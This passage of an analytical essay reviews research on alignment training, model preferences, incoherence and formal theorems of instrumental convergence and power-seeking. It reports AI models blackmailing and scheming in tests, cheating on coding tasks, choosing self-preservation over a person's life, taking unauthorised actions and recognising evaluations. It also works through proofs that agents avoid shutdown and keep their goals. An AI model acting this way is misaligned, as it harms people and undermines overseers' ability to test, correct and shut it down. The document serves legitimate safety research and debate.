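In the advice data, shown in the last row, the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. These examples look much less like the test than those in the other rows, yet they worked as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate automated audit of its conduct, whereas training on near copies of the test lowered the test score without improving the held-out parts of the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude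 to follow and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that developers can teach a model more than how to pass a particular test, but they are weaker evidence that developers can predict what training will do. Kutasov and colleagues call it surprising that direct training did so little and that some of the other methods did so much. They found the good methods by trying many variants and measuring each. Without one step in preparing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles better, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1. So the researchers could steer the model's behaviour fairly well without knowing beforehand which method would do it. This approach works as long as there is time to measure the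 results and try again.

Results from other groups don't yet support a general rule. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested training on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in settings close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning, and realistic tests of chat and agent work showed no substantial difference between the two kinds of document. By contrast, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had been trained on first. These findings are compatible, since the models and training methods differ, but they don't let researchers predict which result a third model would show.

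The most optimistic figure comes from Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). Working on its own, Claude looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including privacy violations, and found improvements for all ten. It judged them by public benchmarks for each failure, the type of measure that made training on near copies look better than it was.

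*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, is more pessimistic. Lindsey's team, which studies what goes on inside models, judged in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes the methods that worked best after others had disappointed. Together, the two documents suggest that developers can achieve good generalisation but do not get it by default, and that they usually learn whether they have it by testing.

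### Do models have stable preferences at all?

All of this assumes that a model has something like settled preferences that training can change. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the question, because a model's answer may vary from one time to the next.

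They then looked for a utility function, a list of numbers saying how much the model values each outcome, that would reproduce the choices. Because the choices vary, their method gives each outcome two numbers: an average value μ and a variance σ² that measures how much the value wobbles. The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

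where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average value one point higher than y and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. A computer adjusts the numbers until the predicted percentages match the observed choices as closely as possible. If no list of numbers fits well, the model doesn't have coherent preferences over these outcomes.

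Utility functions fitted large models' preferences well, and the fit improved with scale. Small models often had circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. More capable models also had more similar utilities, probably because companies train them on overlapping text.

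The models had some values that no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's. But as models became more capable, they became more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, although a few capable models were exceptions.

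These results support both sides of the debate about prediction. Nobody at OpenAI intended those exchange rates. But if capable models converge on similar values because they learn from similar text, a forecaster could learn a lot about the next model by studying the current ones.

The preferences researchers measure depend partly on how they ask. Mazeika and colleagues had checked that the preferences held up under translation and rephrasing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed more than the wording, embedding the same choices in tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. Across more than 1.2 million choices from five models, the task shifted preferences far more than paraphrasing did. The models still ranked types of outcome in broadly the same order, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one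 region equal one in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. In comparisons between countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to context.

The shifts followed a pattern. On subjective questions, such as which country has "better vibes", all five models moved towards poorer countries when writing a video script and towards richer ones when the question came with no task. A forecaster could learn this pattern, but would need to know the context as well as the model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a similar result from 150,000 queries. Models vary their answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so their values form a distribution rather than a fixed point, but in advanced models the distribution clusters around a small core.

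A deeper objection is that a model's answers to a questionnaire may not affect what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models and could predict 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write pieces such as essays and grant proposals, and told them that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the piece written for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

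When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were not already doing their best regardless of the prize. Models wrote worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful, and their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with a version that had no sponsor. That second result suggests that models have some values that affect their work, and that these may be the ones developers deliberately trained in.

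If a preference has to consistently steer what a model does, the reluctance to help a harmful cause is a better candidate than the ten-to-one exchange rate, which changes with the task and doesn't make the model work harder. The exchange rates therefore don't prove that training has already produced strange goals. But later models, trained to pursue long tasks with less supervision, may do more to bring about the outcomes they say they prefer.

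### Random errors and strange goals

A model can be hard to predict because its behaviour is partly random. This is different from having a strange goal, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, devised a way to measure the difference. They asked the same model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that outputs 14 every time has a squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so its squared error, also 16, is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. For multiple-choice questions,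 they used a version of the same split that compares probabilities instead of numerical answers.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. When the researchers divided a model's attempts at a single question into shorter and longer ones, the longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

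As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a toy problem, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to go there reliably.

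Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs may cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, this matters a great deal to the book's argument, because the two kinds of unpredictability call for different responses. Nobody can predict an erratic model's next answer, but its errors point in different directions, so averaging many answers tends to cancel them out. In one test, averaging o4-mini's answers cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. An AI with a stable but strange goal surprises people until they work out what the goal is, and may then be quite easy to predict. Its actions also add up, since each one moves the world towards the same end. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about this second kind of AI, so evidence that models behave randomly doesn't support their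 concern.

The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. The tasks had known right answers, and the researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. The study also measures incoherence as the share of error that is random, so incoherence can rise while the total amount of random error falls. The tests of frontier models used systems from 2025. A mature AI that had reflected on its goals and could check its own work, perhaps by running many copies and comparing their answers, would have the ability and a reason to remove randomness that interfered with those goals.

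Hägele and colleagues sampled a fixed model many times, so their study leaves out, by design, another source of chance: the variation between training runs. The book's forecast is about what would emerge if someone trained the model again, and few experiments have looked at this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* trained each open model twice with different random seeds and counted emergent misalignment as consistent only when it was significant in both runs. Two runs are enough to show that chance affects the result, but far too few to measure how much.

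### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's models already support their theory. In the book's online supplement they list six kinds of incident as evidence that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness":

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in tests, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
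- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They add that such behaviour is rare. They also argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should presumably accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

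S.K., who answered their essay line by line on the forum LessWrong, offers a better candidate for an alien drive. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which told users to post messages about it on Reddit, and Claude models have also shown an interest in spirals. S.K. also points out that nobody had set out to trick Grok into playing Hitler. Grok apparently did so because xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and hardly any human employee would respond to that instruction in the same way.

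Each side is partly right, because "human" can refer to where a behaviour comes from or to what a normal person would do. If Kutasov and colleagues are correct, Claude blackmailed people because it had read stories in which AIs do such things. The behaviour would then come from entirely human material, but through a process not much like a human wanting to survive. Research on narrow fine-tuning raises the same issue. A popular explanation is that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil persona, which would fit the human-drives theory. But results from Li, Dai and colleagues show that fine-tuning doesn't simply cast the model as a villain. When they told a model to play an evil character, its evilness had no relation to how close a prompt was to the training data, whereas in the fine-tuned models it depended heavily on that closeness.

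It matters more to this debate whether human-like drives would be easier to predict or safer. They would give forecasters a better starting point, since people know a lot about flattery and self-deception. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several incidents, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, partly to "motivated reasoning" and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both are familiar human failings, but that familiarity didn't prevent the incidents. S.K. also notes that if AIs had exactly our drives, keeping them decent could be as hard as keeping the Germans of the 1930s from endorsing Nazism. Barnett and colleagues' comparison with superintelligent humans is reassuring only if one would trust such people with the powers of a mature AI.

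### What does friendly behaviour prove?

Chatbots are usually helpful and polite. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is little evidence of what the chatbots' goals are, because training rewarded the behaviour regardless of what motivated it. They also argue that most goals related to playing a friendly role would turn out badly if an AI pursued them hard.

Barnett and colleagues respond to the suspicion that AIs are hiding bad motives with an analogy. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, and one could say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous. But the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot, and they think the same is true of the suspicion about AIs.

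The comparison is good, but it leaves out why people trust the co-worker. They have known thousands of other people who brought food to share, nearly all harmless, and no one picked this colleague from a huge range of candidates for seeming generous. A chatbot's friendliness is much more like that of a salesman on commission, who may well be sincere but would act friendly for the money even if he weren't.

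A single friendly conversation is weak evidence that an AI cares about people. Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to care about people or merely to like playing a friendly role. If a caring AI would behave well in 99 per cent of conversations and a role-playing one in 95 per cent, one friendly conversation raises the probability that it cares from 50 to only 51 per cent. Researchers could in principle tell the two apart after a million similar conversations, but only if they knew both percentages precisely, and nobody does. It would help to observe the AI in a situation where the two kinds behave very differently.

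Barnett and colleagues are right that the existence of many possible bad motives doesn't show that a bad motive is probable, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that everyday friendliness is weak evidence against one. Barnett and colleagues have a stronger argument when they point out that millions of people use AIs in situations that never appeared in training, often with new tools, and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. Good behaviour is stronger evidence when the situation is unfamiliar. S.K. objects that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so even a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. This objection weakens the evidence about plots, but not the evidence about smaller temptations, where models do sometimes have something to gain.

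Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that the book's theory is unfalsifiable. They say that a theory of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) cannot be tested if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but not about earlier systems. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect AIs with today's abilities to be so easy to make friendly, and that the two have declared each new piece of evidence compatible with what they had always believed.

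The charge is fair about the book's final forecast, which no one can check before a mature AI exists. It is less fair about the steps leading to that forecast. The claim that there is no simple relationship between what developers ask for and what they get applies to present models, and experiments could have contradicted it. Training on near copies of the blackmail test could have improved Claude's conduct everywhere, and training on insecure code could have taught GPT-4o to write insecure code and nothing else. But because Yudkowsky and Soares didn't say in advance how often or how badly training would go wrong, the actual results can support their claim only loosely, and the successes in *Teaching Claude Why* can't clearly refute it.

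The rival theory, which appeals to human drives, has the same weakness: it can explain almost any misconduct, because people have done nearly every kind of harm that a chatbot could do with words. Barnett and colleagues do make one more testable claim, that "you do get what you train for", and emergent misalignment is a problem for it. They could reply that a person raised on dishonest work also becomes dishonest in other ways, but that reply is harder to make when the training teaches a taste for bad recorder music. A better test of both theories would be for each side to predict in writing what a new kind of training will do before anyone runs it.

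### From today's models to a mature AI

Tests on present models are most informative about the next few models. Anthropic says it had already described both failings behind its 2026 incidents in documents accompanying earlier models. So the tests had identified the right faults, although they hadn't prevented a misconfigured evaluation from giving the models real systems to attack. Engineers in other fields use this modest kind of foresight to make successive versions of a product safer.

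Some people go further and form a view of what a present model would want if it matured. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub imagines choosing between what, after ideal reflection, Claude 3 Opus would want and what a median human would want. evhub calls the decision close and would probably pick Claude, but remains very worried about future systems. These views are consistent, since one can think that today's training has produced something rather good and still doubt that the methods will work on much more capable AIs.

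Capable models can tell when they are being tested, which is one reason to doubt predictions based on tests. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this has become more common, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed at first to have solved alignment because its misconduct rate in Anthropic's tests was zero, but it had become much better at recognising the tests. Anthropic had also trained that model on imitations of the blackmail scenario, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from this training. A perfect score can therefore result from good values, recognition of the test, or practice on similar questions.

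Researchers can partly get round this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or by looking at the activity inside the network. Lindsey reports that reading the written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team has shifted its efforts towards studying the activity inside the network.

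Even perfect tests would leave a large gap between the circumstances tested and those an AI might later face. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. In this analogy, most tests of AI conduct are like showing the network a new fork of a familiar design. Training a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour carries over to running the world is closer to showing it a two-pronged wooden fork, from below, through a glass table. Li, Dai and colleagues found that the effects of fine-tuning fade as situations become less like the training examples. This might apply to good training as well as bad, in which case a chatbot's good behaviour would be a poor guide to how it would act in such different circumstances. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* shows that the right examples can carry over further than others, but that result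 extended only from giving advice to resisting a staged temptation.

None of these experiments let a model reflect at length on its own goals and then rewrite them, as a mature AI could. Mazeika and colleagues came closest. They described futures in which one of a model's present preferences had reversed, and checked whether the model disliked the reversal more when the preference was strong. This pattern was stronger in larger models. It is a stated attitude, and the researchers stress that present models don't seem to act on it by resisting changes. If later models did act on it, their early preferences would be more likely to last, and their makers would find it harder to correct mistakes.

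## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

Even if neither the theory of training nor tests on present models reveal what a mature AI will want, some of its behaviour might still be predictable. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger's plans can safely guess that the stranger would rather have a full wallet than an empty one, because money helps with most plans.

In 2012, Bostrom described three ways to predict an agent's behavior, only one of which works without any knowledge of the agent's goal. Competent design helps only if developers can reliably give an AI the goal they chose, and the experiments on current models suggest that they can only partly do this. Inheritance from a human template requires knowledge of the human's motives. Language models aren't copies of brains, so learning from human writing gives them at most a looser form of inheritance.

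The remaining way to predict such an agent is through instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that if something would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. His examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Since software can copy itself or move to another machine, the AI need not care about any particular computer. Bostrom therefore thinks that keeping its goals is in a sense more fundamental for such an agent than survival.

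This method should work better as AIs become more intelligent, because a smarter agent is more likely to notice what would help it achieve its goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same reasoning in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of their online supplement. Drivers have many destinations, they write, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel sometimes. They imagine an AI that cares about anywhere from a hundred to ten million strange things, without guessing what those things are. They argue that, whatever those things are, the AI would want to survive, gain resources and avoid competition, so the outcome for people is "relatively insensitive to the details of the AI's steering target". This is how they can call an AI's preferences practically impossible to predict and still be confident about the outcome.

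The argument depends on the claim that these means are useful for almost any goal. Defining "almost any" or "most" requires a way of counting goals, which several researchers have tried to provide.

### Counting the outcomes behind each door

In the simplest case, an agent has to choose between two doors. Behind one door it can have any one of k outcomes, and behind the other any one of m different outcomes. Nobody outside knows how much the agent values each outcome, so suppose that the values are independent random draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the k + m outcomes is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent goes through whichever door leads to its favourite, so it chooses the first door with probability

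k / (k + m).

If an AI can reach nine outcomes by continuing to run and only one by being shut down, k is 9 and m is 1, and the AI avoids shutdown with a probability of 90 per cent. With the same information about the AI's goal, a forecaster would be right nine times in ten when predicting that it will avoid shutdown, but only one time in ten when guessing which of the ten outcomes it will bring about.

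This probability depends on the nine outcomes differing in ways that matter to the agent. If they are trivial variations on one another, so that an agent who likes one likes them all about equally, they count as a single outcome and the probability falls to 50 per cent. It also depends on the agent being able to choose freely among them once it is through the door. If chance picks the outcome instead, the agent compares the average of nine random values with one random value, and it is equally likely to prefer either if the values are spread symmetrically around their mean.

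### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for agents that act over many steps. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning that consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards matter, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ.

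In their main example, the agent starts in a corridor. It can enter the room on the left, enter the room on the right, or shut down, and it can't return to the corridor afterwards. The right-hand room has two spots, C and D, and the agent can stay on either or move between them. The left-hand room also has two spots, A and B. The agent can stay on A, but whenever it visits B it has to go straight back to A. If it shuts down, it stays shut down.

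Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they work out how well an optimal agent would do from a given state under each possible reward function, and take the average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most discounted reward that an agent with reward function R can collect starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting there, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. Spot C has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Spot A is in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that prefers B can be there only every other step.

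These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the agent gets a reward only for being shut down, then the shutdown state has the most POWER of all. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a claim that would hold whatever distribution one started with. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions, in their sense, if at least as many of these reassignments favour it over the alternative as favour the alternative over it. With F(a) standing for the set of all patterns of visits to states that the agent could produce after action a, the theorem is:

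If F(a) contains a copy of F(b), then P(a is optimal) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(b is optimal), for every γ from 0 to 1.

F(a) contains a copy of F(b) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern in F(b) into one in F(a). The theorem also requires that the agent can reach the states that follow a and b only by taking those actions. Informally, if an agent could do everything after going right that it could do after going left, except in different places, then going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left.

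The proof pairs reward functions with each other. Suppose A and B are each worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, so the agent should go left. If A's value is swapped with C's and B's with D's, the agent should go right. The same swap works for every reward function that makes going left best, because every path through the left-hand room has a matching path on the right. But the swap doesn't always change the best choice from right to left. Suppose D is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 and the rest are worth 0. The agent should go right and stay on D. After the swap, D is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1, but unless the agent is extremely short-sighted it should still go right, because getting 0.9 at every step is better than getting 1 at every other step. Across these pairs, going right is therefore best at least as often as going left, and in some pairs it is best under both reward functions.

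The result about shutdown concerns agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such an agent looks for the best place to end up, and shutdown is only one of several. With the independent, equally likely rewards used above, the right-hand room has about a 47 per cent chance of being best, the left-hand room 29 per cent, and shutdown 24 per cent. Shutdown is much less likely to be best in an environment with many more places to end up. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up on one "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions would therefore have Pac-Man avoid the ghost, even though most of them are very different from the game's real scoring rule.

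Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they don't yet understand when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller defines the states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network that the agent can never leave but in which it can move freely between any two states. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of each room, and by the same theorem most reward functions now favour going there. If this is right, people can stop AIs from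 resisting shutdown by offering them Dreamland. Someone might object that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, but that concedes that the number of states was a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

The reply, which repeats the point about nine trivial variations, is more plausible. It weakens the inference from a diagram to the world, but it doesn't put shutdown and survival on an equal footing. An AI that keeps running can affect many things that differ in ways an agent might care about, and a shut-down AI can't.

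### Agents that fall short of the ideal

The theorems about the two rooms describe agents that choose perfectly, which trained systems don't. Some researchers expect trained systems to have a bundle of habits rather than a single thing they maximise. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the approach to agents whose choices are far from optimal, including ones that choose partly at random or learn as they go. They found that many ways of making decisions are "retargetable", which roughly means someone can redirect the agent towards different outcomes by changing its settings.

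Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI that falls short of ideal rationality would still tend to pursue useful means. An AI that can do every kind of intellectual work will almost certainly be able to plan, because planning is a flexible way to solve problems, and an AI that plans should notice that resources would help. Even an AI that ran on habits alone would have learned the habits that worked in training, which could include acquiring resources. This is a persuasive case that such an AI would sometimes seek power, but it is less persuasive about how far the AI would go, because a habit of gathering resources for a task might switch off once the task is done.

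### How certain is the choice?

Turner and colleagues prove which action wins more often, but not whether it wins 51 times in a hundred or every time. They also make a substantial assumption about the agent's goals, that it adds up rewards step by step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops that assumption. In this model, the agent moves through a decision tree in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. It can have any preferences among the outcomes, provided it maximises expected utility, which is the average of its utilities for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

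To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney defines a "randomly generated" utility function as one that comes from a probability distribution with three properties:

- It is symmetric. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes.
- It is regular. It rules out no region of possible utility functions in advance, however small.
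- It is almost surely non-uniform. There is no chance that the agent values every outcome equally, since such an agent would have no goals at all.

The definition doesn't require the utilities to be independent of one another or to follow any particular curve. Tarsney doesn't claim that such a distribution fairly represents a real AI.

Each strategy the agent might follow gives it a lottery, in the sense of a list of outcomes with their probabilities. At any point in the tree, the agent has a certain set of lotteries to choose from, and Tarsney treats power as having a wider set. Something is then a convergent goal to one of three degrees. It is weakly convergent if, in a choice between two positions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the one with more of it, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to. The claim has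 to be true for every distribution with the three properties. Tarsney considers four ways in which one position might offer a wider set than another:

| What makes the first position more powerful | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: it offers every lottery that the second offers, and more | More than 50% (strict) |
| Interiority: the second position's lotteries all lie strictly inside its range, so it has room to spare in every direction | 100% (absolute) |
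| Permuted inclusion: it would satisfy inclusion if one relabelled the outcomes | At least 50% (weak) |
| Permuted interiority: it would satisfy interiority if one relabelled the outcomes | More than 50% (strict) |

With inclusion, an agent can't lose by choosing the more powerful position, because that position still offers every lottery the other one does. Some agents strictly prefer one of the extra lotteries, and the rest are indifferent and choose at random, so agents choose the more powerful position more than half the time. With interiority, every agent gains from the more powerful position, because the agent can start from its favorite lottery in the weaker position and shift a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will therefore accept some loss, or some small risk of a bad outcome, to get into the more powerful position.

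Relabelling makes the claim weaker, because the agent may care about the particular outcomes on offer. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more choice, but the second lottery doesn't change whether any agent goes down. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, one with the opposite preference will go down, and the two preferences are equally likely.

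Tarsney uses these results to support some of the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that no longer exists can't act, so it faces a single lottery. If it could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, then survival gives it every option that death does, and normally many more. Free information likewise can't remove any option, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may come close to widening an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this claim is quite idealised.

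In practice, almost every choice closes off some options while opening others. Someone who takes a powerful job gives up a quiet life, and neither inclusion nor interiority can rank those two choices.

### Where ignorance gives no answer

Tarsney proves that no numerical measure of power can rank every pair of positions so that random agents tend to choose the one with the higher number. Such a measure would help forecasters.

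Here is the proof for three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves each of the other two with a probability of 50 per cent. In the other position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 60 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for two of the outcomes and 0 for the third, gets an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 by making a good one more likely. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the other two, gets 0.5 by ruling out a bad outcome and 0.6 by making the good one more likely.

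| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (1, 1, 0) | **1** | 0.8 |
| Hard to please (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | **0.6** |

If nearly all random agents are easy to please, nearly all will choose to rule out an outcome, and if nearly all are hard to please, nearly all will choose to boost one. Distributions that satisfy Tarsney's definition of a random utility function can come as close as one likes to either extreme. The forecaster has no idea which outcomes the agent likes in either case, so that ignorance doesn't determine which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

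A forecaster therefore needs to know something about how an AI rates most futures compared with the best one, even without knowing which futures it prefers. An AI that finds most futures nearly as good as the best mainly wants protection against a few terrible ones, while an AI that finds most futures nearly worthless wants the means to bring about the few it prizes. Yudkowsky and Soares have the second kind in mind, since they expect that none of the AI's strange aims would be best served by people being happy, alive and free. They may be right, but that is a claim about what the AI wants, and it doesn't follow from our being unable to predict what it wants.

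The gap closes as the power on offer becomes more complete. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any agent, because the agent can bring about its favourite outcome, whatever that is. Both agents in the example would choose absolute power over ruling out or boosting an outcome, although the easy-to-please agent would do just as well by ruling out the bad one. Real agents probably can't have absolute power, but the value of a position changes smoothly as its options change, so near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

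An agent deciding whether to seek power has to weigh what it could gain against what it already has. Suppose that near-absolute power is worth 1 to an AI, a failed attempt to get it is worth 0, and carrying on as before is worth u. The AI should make the attempt only if its chance of success is greater than u. If u is 0.2, it needs a chance of just over 20 per cent, and if u is 0.95, it needs more than 95 per cent. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about AIs that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but possibly rather little about AIs in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for complete control.

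An AI might also dislike seeking power so much that no gain would outweigh the dislike. If so, no goal is absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that this needn't affect the weaker claims, because someone who knows nothing about an AI's preferences has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. Developers who have trained the AI to dislike power do have such a reason, but Tarsney's results don't cover the effects of training.

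### Valuing power and pursuing it

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses similar tools but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It first separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation combines: that power, technology and resources would be useful to an agent, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Only the second claim can be used to predict what an AI will do. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take a lot of time and would probably fail.

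Gallow then imagines a superintelligent AI with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. The forecaster has the same expectation of how much the AI will like each possible world, and thinks the true value is as likely to be above that expectation by any given amount as below it by the same amount. Learning how much the AI likes one world doesn't help the forecaster predict how much it likes another. A "world" includes everything that happens, including the AI's own actions, so the AI may care about its actions as well as their results.

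If an AI with random desires makes a single choice between two actions, it is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the actions are. For example, if it chooses between calculating digits of pi and taking over the world, and makes no further choices afterwards, random desires favour neither. This is for the same reason that the nine outcomes lost their advantage when chance picked among them.

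Gallow found three biases. The first favours actions that leave less to chance when there are three or more to choose from. The expected utility of an action that might lead to many different worlds is an average of many random values, so it tends to be middling. An action with a certain result is more likely to have a very high or very low utility, and the AI chooses it when the utility is high. The bias is small in simple cases. If one action has a certain result, each of two others is a coin toss between two worlds, and the AI's values follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the certain action has about a 37 per cent probability of being best, compared with 33 per cent without the bias. Gallow also proves that every action in a three-way choice has at least a 25 per cent probability of being best, so none can have more than 50 per cent.

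An AI with unknown goals is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can keep its present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Changing its desires leads to one possible outcome, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two. If the values of all three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with a probability of two-thirds, which follows from the two-door formula with k = 2 and m = 1. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, and Gallow expects the same bias in many other decisions, though not all.

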